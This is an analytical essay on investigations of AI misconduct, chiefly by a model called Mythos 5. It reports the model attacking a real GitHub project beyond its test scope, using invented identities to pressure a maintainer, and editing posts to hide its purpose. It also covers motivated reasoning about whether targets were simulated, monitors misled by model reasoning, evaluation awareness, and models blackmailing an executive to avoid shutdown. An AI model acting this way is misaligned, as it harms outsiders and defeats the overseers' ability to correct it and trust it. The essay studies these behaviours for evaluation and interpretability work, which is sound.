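Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, at every token. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two extra language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and predicts the original numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor predict the activation accurately, so a description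 that leaves out something important should earn a lower reward.

The researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The paper's NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions carried most, but not all, of the information in the activations.

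This score does not require a description to be true, or even readable. To get readable English, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary text summaries, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. To check whether the two models had developed a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie in what the words mean.

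The template lens, or T-lens, is cruder. It averages the activations that come just before a particular word, such as "perhaps", across a large collection of text, then measures how closely an activation from the incident resembles that average. A high score means that the network was in a state like the one that usually precedes "perhaps", even if it went on to write something else. Because the T-lens produces only a score for a single word, its output can't contain invented details, but it also reveals little about what the model was uncertain of.

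### Three results and their innocent explanations

Anthropic applied the T-lens to sentences in which Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated. The sentences contained no hedges, but words of uncertainty such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched set of control sentences.

Hidden doubt would explain the difference, but so would the kind of sentence. "This is a simulated payment service" is a guess about something the model couldn't observe directly, and people often hedge such guesses in ordinary writing. The model might enter a "probably"-like state whenever it writes one, however confident it is. It also had other things to be unsure about, such as whether the next email provider would accept its registration. The control rate is about 70% of the rate in the simulation sentences, so most of this signal isn't specific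 to simulations.

Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that something was real. Anthropic counted only cases where the surrounding text didn't contain the word "real" or question the simulation, because the NLA could otherwise have picked up the idea from the text. In one case, the model wrote that it was on a simulated checkout page run by the payment company Stripe and entered a test card number, while the NLA description referred to a real Stripe page. In another, the model assumed that the simulation's designers had provided a source of cryptocurrency for players, while the description called a wallet "real, funded, and completely unauthenticated".

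The word "real" in these descriptions is ambiguous. A programmer who says "I finally got a real login page" means that it isn't an error message. A "real" wallet might be one that works, whether or not it is in a simulation. The word may also come from the verbalizer, which is itself a language model, rather than from the model's private thoughts. If the activation encoded only a Stripe page with a payment button and card fields, the verbalizer might call the page real because most such pages are. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 had mostly judged the incident's evidence to be real when they saw it out of context. A verbalizer that started as a copy of the same model, and sees one activation at a time, could be making much the same judgment.

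Anthropic gives no figure for how often the NLA produces this signal when the model is in an actual simulation and has every reason to believe it, and any estimate of hidden belief depends heavily on that figure. Suppose the signal appeared in 60% of actions where the model took its target to be real, and in 10% of actions where it took the target to be fake (the false alarm rate). A rate of 19% would then imply that the model took the target to be real in about 18% of these actions. If the false alarm rate were 15%, the estimate would fall to about 9%. If it were 19%, the result would provide no evidence of hidden belief.

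For the third result, Anthropic looked at 2,430 answers to follow-up questions in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. It ran the NLA five times on each answer and counted a signal of rationalization as stable if at least three runs flagged ten or more tokens. By this standard, 103 answers, or 4%, had a stable signal of rationalization. One NLA description read "building a justification for continuing".

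Anthropic itself offers an innocent explanation. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it probably would have continued the task afterward, so the description may simply summarize the text. A lawyer drafting a closing argument is also building a justification, and an accurate description of that work wouldn't reveal whether the lawyer believes the argument.

For its unreleased research model, Anthropic did have a comparison group. The same test found stable rationalization in 10 of the 210 answers where that model said it wouldn't attack a real target but carried on anyway, and in none of the answers where it accepted that the target was real and chose to stop. This comparison offers limited reassurance. If the comparison group was the 15 remaining answers to the same question, a signal that occurs in about 5% of answers would be missing from all 15 nearly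 half the time by chance. The answers also differ in content, because a model that is stopping doesn't write a justification for continuing, so the NLA has none to summarize.

The research model's results also count slightly in the tools' favor. Its activations showed consistent rationalization at one point in the original run, after it had established that its internet access was real. Anthropic found no sign elsewhere in the model's reasoning that it was hiding doubts or a belief that its environment was real. The tools evidently don't detect hidden doubts in every model that reasons about simulations, although this model had less to hide because it had discussed its doubts openly and at length.

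### Why Anthropic trusted the words more

Anthropic cautions that NLAs sometimes invent things and that T-lens scores for single words are hard to interpret, but it treats agreement between the tools as meaningful evidence that the activations encoded a concept. In the PyPI case they agreed only loosely, because the T-lens found uncertainty while the NLA found "real". Uncertainty would point toward recklessness and "real" toward knowledge, and neither tool gives a probability that would help to choose between them. Both tools also read the same model's activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources would be.

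Anthropic ranks these readings below the model's words because researchers have more experience with words, the same reason it gave in the case of resampling. This reason has some merit, since an investigator can compare a sentence in the transcript with what the model had just read and what it did next, but nobody can tell by looking at a list of numbers that a description of it is wrong. Still, being familiar with words doesn't make them accurate, and Anthropic's own monitoring shows how trusting them can mislead. When one of its automated monitors could see the model's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because it accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

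Anthropic expects this problem to get worse. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that incident investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that interpretability is suited to such questions. Tools that translate activations into text already support some of Anthropic's production monitors, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

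A tool can be good enough for monitoring but not nearly good enough to support a finding of fault, because a monitor's false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the reviewer similarly expects the J-lens, a related Anthropic tool, to produce many false positives and to be useful mostly for suggesting hypotheses. That is about the right role for the PyPI readings too. They give investigators a reason to suspect unspoken doubt and some places in the transcript to look for it.

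### Invented details and mistaken topics

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked NLA descriptions against the text the model had been reading and found false claims at a substantial rate, which further training didn't reduce. Most errors were near misses. When the model had read a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. General themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this test can't verify an individual claim.

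Anthropic's rule for rationalization, which required a signal in three out of five runs, uses the finding about recurrence. The rule protects against random invention but not against a consistent error, such as a verbalizer that calls every Stripe page real, because repeating the process repeats the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, and no one can check claims about what a model believed in the same way.

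In their work on evaluation awareness, they ran the NLA on 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside Anthropic to see how often it would wrongly indicate that the model thought it was being tested. It did so in two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The NLA had apparently detected the topic of the conversation rather than a belief that the model was being tested. In the PyPI transcript, whether things were real or simulated was a topic throughout, so the same mistake could easily produce a "this is real" signal.

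The timing of a signal can also change its meaning. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch as it wrote the answer and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate technique, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, showed that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied mainly on that result. Investigators who considered only the word "deception" would have accused the model of planning to deceive without evidence of a plan.

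### From a concept to a cause

Finding a concept in a network's activations doesn't show that the concept influenced the network's behavior. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) takes as an axiom that a component counts as influential only if intervening on it meaningfully changes the model's behavior. Researchers who find internal signs of bias in hiring models have to meet the same requirement.

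Researchers can use NLAs to intervene on a model by editing a description, having the reconstructor turn both the original and the edited version into activations, and adding the difference to the model's activations as it runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the references to rabbits in the descriptions to mice, the model tended to end the line with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time.

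That result may show only that adding "mouse" to the activations makes the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this difficulty. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. When a user asked for an odd number, the model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed the reward for even numbers to a penalty in the NLA descriptions, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Random changes of the same kind had less effect. Since the edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, this is good evidence that a representation of the reward influenced the choice.

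Anthropic reports no experiment of this kind for the PyPI incident. In such an experiment, researchers would return to action 67, strengthen the representation that the registry was real, and count how often the model went ahead. If it stopped, that would show that the representation could affect its conduct but had been too weak, if present at all, to do so in the original run. If it went ahead as often as before, while readily admitting in follow-up answers that the registry was real, the result would be worse for the model, because it would suggest that the model could hold the belief and attack anyway. Researchers would have to measure what the model did, because the earlier resampling had shown that its remarks could change without its conduct changing.

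Criminal law doesn't generally require knowledge to be a cause of the act. The roofer, for example, knows the slate will hit his neighbor, but the neighbor's presence plays no part in his decision to drop it. So a prosecutor who had somehow established that Mythos 5 knew the registry was real would not also need to prove that this knowledge made it publish the package.

It is harder to establish that the model knew. If the roofer has an unopened letter on his desk warning him that children play in the yard, he has the information but doesn't know it. A network may similarly contain information that the rest of it never uses. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. It should be accurate where the model could be expected to get things right, fit coherently with the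 model's other representations, work the same way across different subjects, and be used by the model in producing its output. The last condition would be met if changing the representation changed the model's answers or made it look for a simulated registry instead, even if the representation played no part in the harmful act.

The PyPI readings don't yet meet any of these conditions. The 44 "real" signals were accurate in the sense that the internet was real, but a tool that always produced "real" would have been just as accurate.

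### Checking a lie detector without known lies

A lie detector can't be more reliable than the labeled examples used to build it. Researchers can get examples from people by asking volunteers to lie about a playing card, although that differs from lying about a crime. For a language model, they first have to decide what counts as a lie. A false statement isn't enough, because the model may believe it, and a model that says something false because it was told to may be playing a role.

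In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They consider several workarounds and find them valuable but insufficient by themselves. The PyPI transcript would be a poor example to add, because investigators disagree about whether Mythos 5 was deceiving anyone. If researchers labeled the transcript deceptive and trained a detector on it, a positive result from that detector would not show that the label was correct.

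Levinstein and Herrmann had raised a related objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They tested probes that other researchers had trained to distinguish true from false statements using a model's activations, and found that the probes failed to generalize even to simple negations of similar statements. They also argued that a probe can learn something that merely coincides with truth in the training examples, such as whether most people would agree with a statement. They treated whether language models have beliefs as an open empirical question, and thought a model might well need to keep track of what is true to predict text.

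Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly avoid this circularity by testing whether their measurements change when they should. They can't observe whether a model believes it is being tested, but they can create situations that should make the belief more or less likely. NLA signals of evaluation awareness were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and less common after researchers made the tests more realistic. This held even where the models hardly ever mentioned being tested. It shows that the measurements change as expected on average, but it doesn't establish what the model believed in any particular transcript, which is usually what a case about fault requires.

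A similar check is possible for the PyPI incident. The one-line notice that made Mythos 5 give up its original route probably changed what the model took to be true. Investigators could collect activations from reruns with that notice and from reruns in an obvious simulation, then have graders score the NLA descriptions without knowing which reruns they came from. This would give hit and false alarm rates for this model in this situation. The labels would still depend on an interpretation of the model's behavior.

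### Brain scans in court

American courts have long dealt with machines meant to reveal a hidden state of mind. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court in Washington, D.C., excluded a test that claimed to detect lies from a defendant's blood pressure, because the relevant scientists hadn't generally accepted it. Some states still use that standard. Federal courts now follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether a technique has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether it is generally accepted. Since a 2023 amendment, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers expert testimony, has expressly required the side offering the testimony to show that it is more likely than not reliable.

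The closest precedent for reading activations is *United States v. Semrau* (2012). Federal prosecutors had charged Lorne Semrau, a psychologist in Tennessee, with defrauding health insurance programs, and the main question was whether he had billed them wrongly on purpose. Semrau offered the results of brain scans by Cephos, a company that claimed to detect lies from changes in blood flow. One scan indicated that he was telling the truth about some of the billing, but another indicated that he was lying about the rest. The company's head attributed the second result to fatigue and scanned him again, and this time the scan indicated that he was telling the truth.

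The trial court excluded the scans, and the Sixth Circuit agreed. Laboratory studies had reported high accuracy, but no one knew the error rate in real-world use, where people have a great deal to lose. Semrau's scans also differed from those in the studies. The company's head could say only that Semrau's answers were truthful overall, not whether any particular answer was. The court was also troubled that Semrau had taken the test without telling the prosecution, since he could have kept a bad result to himself.

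Most of these objections apply to the PyPI readings. Researchers have tested NLAs and published the results, but the detailed accuracy figures come from other Claude models and concern claims about text. The error rate for claims about belief is unknown. Anthropic chose its own threshold for a stable signal, and there is no outside standard for it. Anthropic, which built the tools, describes their results in this case as weak. Like the scans, the readings are better evidence of a pattern across many answers than of the model's state when it published the package.

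In other respects, activations could eventually become better evidence than brain scans. Investigators can take repeated measurements from the model that acted, so they don't have to extrapolate from volunteers to a defendant. An opposing party with access to the model could repeat every measurement or choose different ones, while Semrau's prosecutors couldn't have done anything comparable with his brain.

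Unlike brain scans, NLA descriptions are in plain English, so jurors who read "building a justification for continuing" may take it for a confession, when it is one language model's description of another's activations. Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value, and the Sixth Circuit relied on that rule as well in *Semrau*. The hearsay rule, which excludes many out-of-court statements, would probably help less. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker placed automatically by Google Earth wasn't hearsay because a program, not a person, had made it.

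If an Anthropic researcher testified about the readings, Rule 702 would apply as usual. Proposed Rule 707 covers the case where a party offers the NLA's output without an expert. It would require machine-generated evidence to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements whenever the same evidence would have to meet them coming from a witness, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the ordinary schedule, it could take effect no earlier than December 1, 2027. For now, a party offering such output without an expert can try to authenticate it under Rule 901 by showing that the process that produced it is accurate, but no one has yet shown this for an NLA's claims about what a model believed.

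## The GitHub incident and what outside investigators could show

Most of the evidence about the PyPI incident comes from Anthropic, which was investigating its own model. Mythos 5 caused a second incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the British government, so another group had transcripts to study and could run its own experiments.

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks in which agents had to find a hidden piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff then found that Mythos 5 had proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers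 share code. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they install.

*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model, after its permitted attempts failed, noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub. It guessed that the machine might be downloading from a project there and searched for one. The project it chose to attack belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test. The model researched them, invented several identities, and used these to pressure a maintainer, who helps decide which changes the project accepts, to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world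 harm.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs weren't independent, so 9 out of 43 shouldn't be read as a 21% chance that Mythos 5 misbehaves. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. A misconfigured prompt also ruled out the intended solution in some runs, although the model acted the same way in other runs with the right instructions.

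### What the false identities prove

On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the model's conduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the GitHub run in depth and then covers the other eight runs. Constantin reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the use of invented people to pressure a real person as "a severe form of dishonesty". These descriptions are more credible because a developer has little to gain from describing its own product this way.

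A charge of dishonesty needs less evidence than a charge of knowingly attacking a stranger. Mythos 5 made up the identities, so it can't have believed they were real people. Editing old posts after a challenge makes little sense except as an attempt to hide their purpose. The PyPI incident involved no such concealment.

It is less clear whether the model thought it was deceiving real people. Companies sometimes hire security testers to send fake emails to their employees, and a tester who does this deceives people on purpose but does nothing wrong. If he writes to the wrong company by mistake, his deception is just as deliberate, but his fault is that he didn't check the address. Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", and if it believed that they were part of the exercise, hiding its purpose from them was no worse than sending the tester's emails. Hiding it from AISI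 would have been harder to excuse, since AISI had set the exercise, but AISI describes the model hiding its purpose from people on GitHub. The false identities show that the model intended to deceive, but not that it thought a real person would be deceived.

In August, AISI said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In October, AISI investigated the question by changing what the model had been told.

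### Replaying the attack with better information

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, started from the moment Mythos 5 was about to submit its harmful code. They had software condense the transcript up to that point into the usual kind of summary. The original summary called the maintainers "personas", so the researchers first replaced such words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, as if the model had learned these facts earlier in the run, including that it was on the live public internet, that the accounts were older than the exercise, that the maintainers were real people outside its authorized targets, and that the attack would not lead to the hidden data.

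The researchers let the model continue from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns. Another AI model generated the results of its commands, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they gave copies of the model the same summary and asked whether attacking would harm real people and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

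With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its conduct didn't change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack the maintainers and to undo what it had already done to them. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, and in one of those it reasoned about the contradictions in its summary.

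Some of this persistence may be an artifact. The edited summary still listed the attack among its ranked next steps. A model that reads both "these are real people" and its own plan to attack them has mixed instructions, and it may follow the plan because the plan lists actions to take. The researchers also counted preparations for an attack as continuing it. But other models received the same summaries, including the plan, and Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, so the contradiction didn't force the attack, though it may have made it easier.

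The replays resemble Anthropic's reruns of the PyPI incident, where adding signs that the network was real changed what the model said but not what it did. In both cases, a direct notice or prohibition worked much better than facts from which the model could have reached the same conclusion. A person who stops when ordered to, but not when they learn there is a victim, seems to care more about orders than about victims.

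If Mythos 5 pleaded mistake, it would presumably add that it would have stopped had it known the truth. The replays are strong evidence against that, but they don't show that it knew the truth in July. The law separates the two questions: a man who takes a stranger's coat from a restaurant, honestly believing it is his own, is not a thief, even if he would have taken it knowing it wasn't. Copies given the neutral summary and no clarifications usually did not say that the attack was both harmful and out of scope, and the summary from the real run was more misleading. The experiment therefore reveals a good deal about the model's character and much less about its state of mind when it wrote to the maintainer.

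### Knowing the answer and acting on it

Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 and five of the other six models in their main comparison attacked people despite saying, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 did not show this gap between answers and actions. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, but it was slight or absent in Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

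A gap like this could mean that a model knows its action is harmful and goes ahead anyway, or that it doesn't consider the harm until someone asks. In the replays, only 11 to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The remaining runs suggest that the model didn't think about the harm, which in a person would be negligence. Recklessness fits better where the model did mention the danger. In one such run, Mythos 5 noticed that a real user was active in a discussion it was about to tamper with, reminded itself to be careful, and added that "this is presumably staged".

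The researchers suspect that Mythos 5's safety training carried over well to direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks. They say testing this would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model, which they didn't have. This is probably the main limit on outside investigators in this case. With the model, its full chain of thought and the transcripts, they could establish what it does under many conditions, but not how it came to behave that way.

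The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of its 25 attacks with all 16 clarifications in place. As each attack went on, the model said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with its task. If it had been learning from experience, its observations should have supported those claims too. The researchers had Opus 5 judge the results of the model's commands without seeing its reasoning. Opus 5 judged the results to be evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, neutral in six, and evidence for a link in only one. The poor quality of the simulation is another possible explanation, but Mythos 5 rarely considered that the results might be fake, doing so in only 9% of its replays. The model's stated beliefs therefore changed along with its plan, and usually against the evidence.

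### Fifteen bad arguments

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that he wasn't. They counted how often its responses used each of 15 types of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of responses, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was himself an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the only route it had found must be the intended one. In 17%, it reasoned that the maintainer couldn't be an outsider because no legitimate exercise would authorize an attack on one, an argument that would excuse attacking anybody.

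All the models Järviniemi and colleagues tested made some of these arguments, but Mythos 5 made the most. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" for two reasons. First, Mythos 5 made more of the errors than weaker Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Second, every invalid argument favored the conclusion that the target was simulated.

The second reason is weaker than it looks because the maintainer was real. Ordinary bad arguments would therefore tend to favor the conclusion that he was simulated, and graders who know he was real may be slow to notice bad arguments that he was. A better test would use a maintainer who was part of the exercise. A careless model should then make some bad arguments that he is real, while a model whose reasoning was biased toward continuing should make few or none. Until someone runs that test, the drift in the model's answers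 during the attacks is better evidence of motivated reasoning than the number of bad arguments.

The researchers also told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real and report back. Mythos 5 concluded every time that he was simulated, while the other models mostly concluded that he was real. The investigation took place in a simulation, so it's hard to say what a careful investigator should have concluded.

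### A hundred invented scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 fully simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the July behavior was a fluke. Each exercise gave the model an authorized target and a record of failed attempts against it. The researchers counted how often the model targeted an outsider instead and tried to deliver harmful code.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given when it didn't |
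| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

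Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked, but they gave different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly said that an attack would be wrong or against the rules, while GPT-5.5 mostly said that it wouldn't work, so GPT-5.5 might well attack if someone made it easier. The 8% attack rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when it ran out of room for text.

GPT-6 Astra's rate is the hardest to interpret. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September that the model attacked more often than its predecessors. But in 89% of its runs, Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of its runs, and the other models in less than 10%. Astra also mentioned real-world harm in 99% of the runs in which it attacked, compared with 40% for Mythos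 5. Attacking after considering the harm seems worse than attacking without considering it, unless the model has also correctly concluded that the attack can't harm anyone.

### Better training or better recognition of tests

AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they tested and kept attacking after investigators told it that its targets were real. The two groups shared findings as they worked, and a few researchers on each side read the same unredacted transcripts, so their conclusions aren't fully independent. Both also found that newer Claude models behaved better. Constantin reports that newer models began the same attack far less often in Anthropic's replays.

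XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models improved. In its September assessment of the PyPI incident and others, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning was declining across its released models. It suggested that updated training environments were the cause, though it could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's bias. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI say they can't confidently credit training, because the newer models are also much more likely to suspect that someone is testing their alignment, meaning their willingness to act as intended.

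Two kinds of suspicion distort results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it wouldn't do to real people, which makes it look worse than it is. One that thinks someone is checking its conduct may behave better than usual. AISI uses "evaluation awareness" for the second kind, though many writers use the term for both.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways. The simplest is to count how often a model mentions the possibility of a test in its chain of thought. Mythos 5 did so in 2% of the simulated exercises. Researchers can also ask the model afterward what the exercise was for, and Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly an alignment test 45% of the time. The difference could reflect suspicions the model didn't write down, or guesses it made only because someone asked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk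 and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of models working as research assistants in a simulated AI lab, likewise treated a model's ability to tell a test from real use separately from its tendency to try to do so.

The third method uses the model's activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of being tested to something the model chose to do. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about what the awareness did. A score of 6 could mean that the model refrained from sabotage or that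 it wrote a more polite refusal.

Without that information, good conduct in a test is weak evidence. A model might attack half the time when it doesn't suspect a test, never attack when it does, and suspect a test in 95% of its test runs. It would then attack in 2.5% of those runs, the same rate as a model that has improved and now attacks 2.5% of the time everywhere. Investigators could tell the two apart by looking only at the runs without suspicion, where the first model would still attack half the time. But this works only if the model writes its suspicions down, and even then the comparison could mislead, since suspicion probably arises most often in the scenarios where the bait is most obvious.

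The available numbers don't settle the dispute, but they count somewhat against each side. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked in at most 1% of AISI's invented exercises, but both frequently attacked in its replays of the real incident, and both took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs in Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI case. If training had simply fixed the problem, the improvement should have carried over better to the replays and the simulation. One explanation is that the invented exercises looked more like tests, and models did wonder less often in the replays whether their results were fake. The other is that the replays began with an attack already under way, which the models may have just continued.

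Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, while Opus 5 often did. Opus 5.5 scored only four points higher for evaluation awareness in Anthropic's audits, and if those audits apply here, such a small difference can't explain so large a change in conduct. But the audits cover other situations, so they may not apply, and AISI's researchers, who read the Opus 5.5 replays, thought that its greater suspicion of an alignment test might partly account for its restraint. From these figures, I think both test awareness and a real change in the model contributed. Suppressing a model's awareness of the test and counting its attacks again could show how much each contributed, but nobody has yet published that experiment.

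### When a model says that nothing is real

Järviniemi and colleagues advise people who test models to treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model says it is in a simulation. The obvious objection is that this punishes models that are right about being in a simulation. Nobody blames a player for shooting characters in a video game, and a model that correctly recognizes a staged victim has likewise hurt no one and intended no harm.

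Part of the reply is that models say this about real situations too. The researchers cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often this happens in the company's internal use. Suppose a model says that its surroundings are fake in 24% of tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in AISI's exercises, and in 0.76% of real tasks, and that it performs 1,000 real tasks for every test. It would then say so about 7,600 times in real tasks for every 240 times in tests. Only about 3% of these statements would be true, even though the model is about thirty times more likely to make one in a test. Anyone who routinely excused misconduct because of such statements would therefore mostly be excusing misconduct in real tasks.

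The case for the advice also depends on whether the belief changes what the model does. Mythos 5's attacks continued when AISI varied the information, so the model's claim that the maintainer was simulated deserves very little weight as an excuse. AISI left Astra out of the main analysis of the replays because it so often suspected a simulation, so there is no comparably clear evidence that Astra would attack people it believed to be real. The researchers point out that Astra's attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, whether or not anyone could be hurt. That criticism is fair, but ignoring the limits of an assignment is a lesser fault than being willing to harm a stranger, and a 32% attack rate against fabricated strangers is much better evidence of the first than of the second.

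The advice suits its intended audience, who have to decide how far to trust a model before it harms anyone and can err toward suspicion. It doesn't apply directly to judging a particular act. A tester can reasonably treat Mythos 5's simulated attacks as evidence of what it will do next, but someone deciding whether it knowingly wronged the GitHub maintainer still has to ask what it believed he was at the time.

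## The blackmail experiments and what a model was trying to achieve

Even if we knew what Mythos 5 believed, we still wouldn't know what it was trying to achieve, because the same act can serve several purposes. Much of the research on telling these purposes apart concerns models that seemed to be trying to survive.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several companies in the role of "Alex", an AI that monitors a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. In the main version, the model's instructions also gave it the goal of serving American interests, which the company was abandoning and the replacement model would not share. Nobody told the models to threaten anyone, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini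 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs.

The researchers repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they closed off the honest alternatives. For example, employees had already tried to change Kyle's mind, and the rest of the board could not be reached. The rates are therefore poor estimates of how often these models would have blackmailed people in ordinary use. Comparisons between versions of the scenario are more informative.

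| Model | Blackmail, with a goal conflict and a threat of replacement | Blackmail, with the threat only | Leaking secret documents, with the goal conflict only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

In the threat-only version, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails described its replacement as an improved system with the same priorities. In the version with only a goal conflict, the model was guaranteed to keep running, and a supposed rival company asked it for confidential blueprints. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in one run of Llama 4 Maverick.

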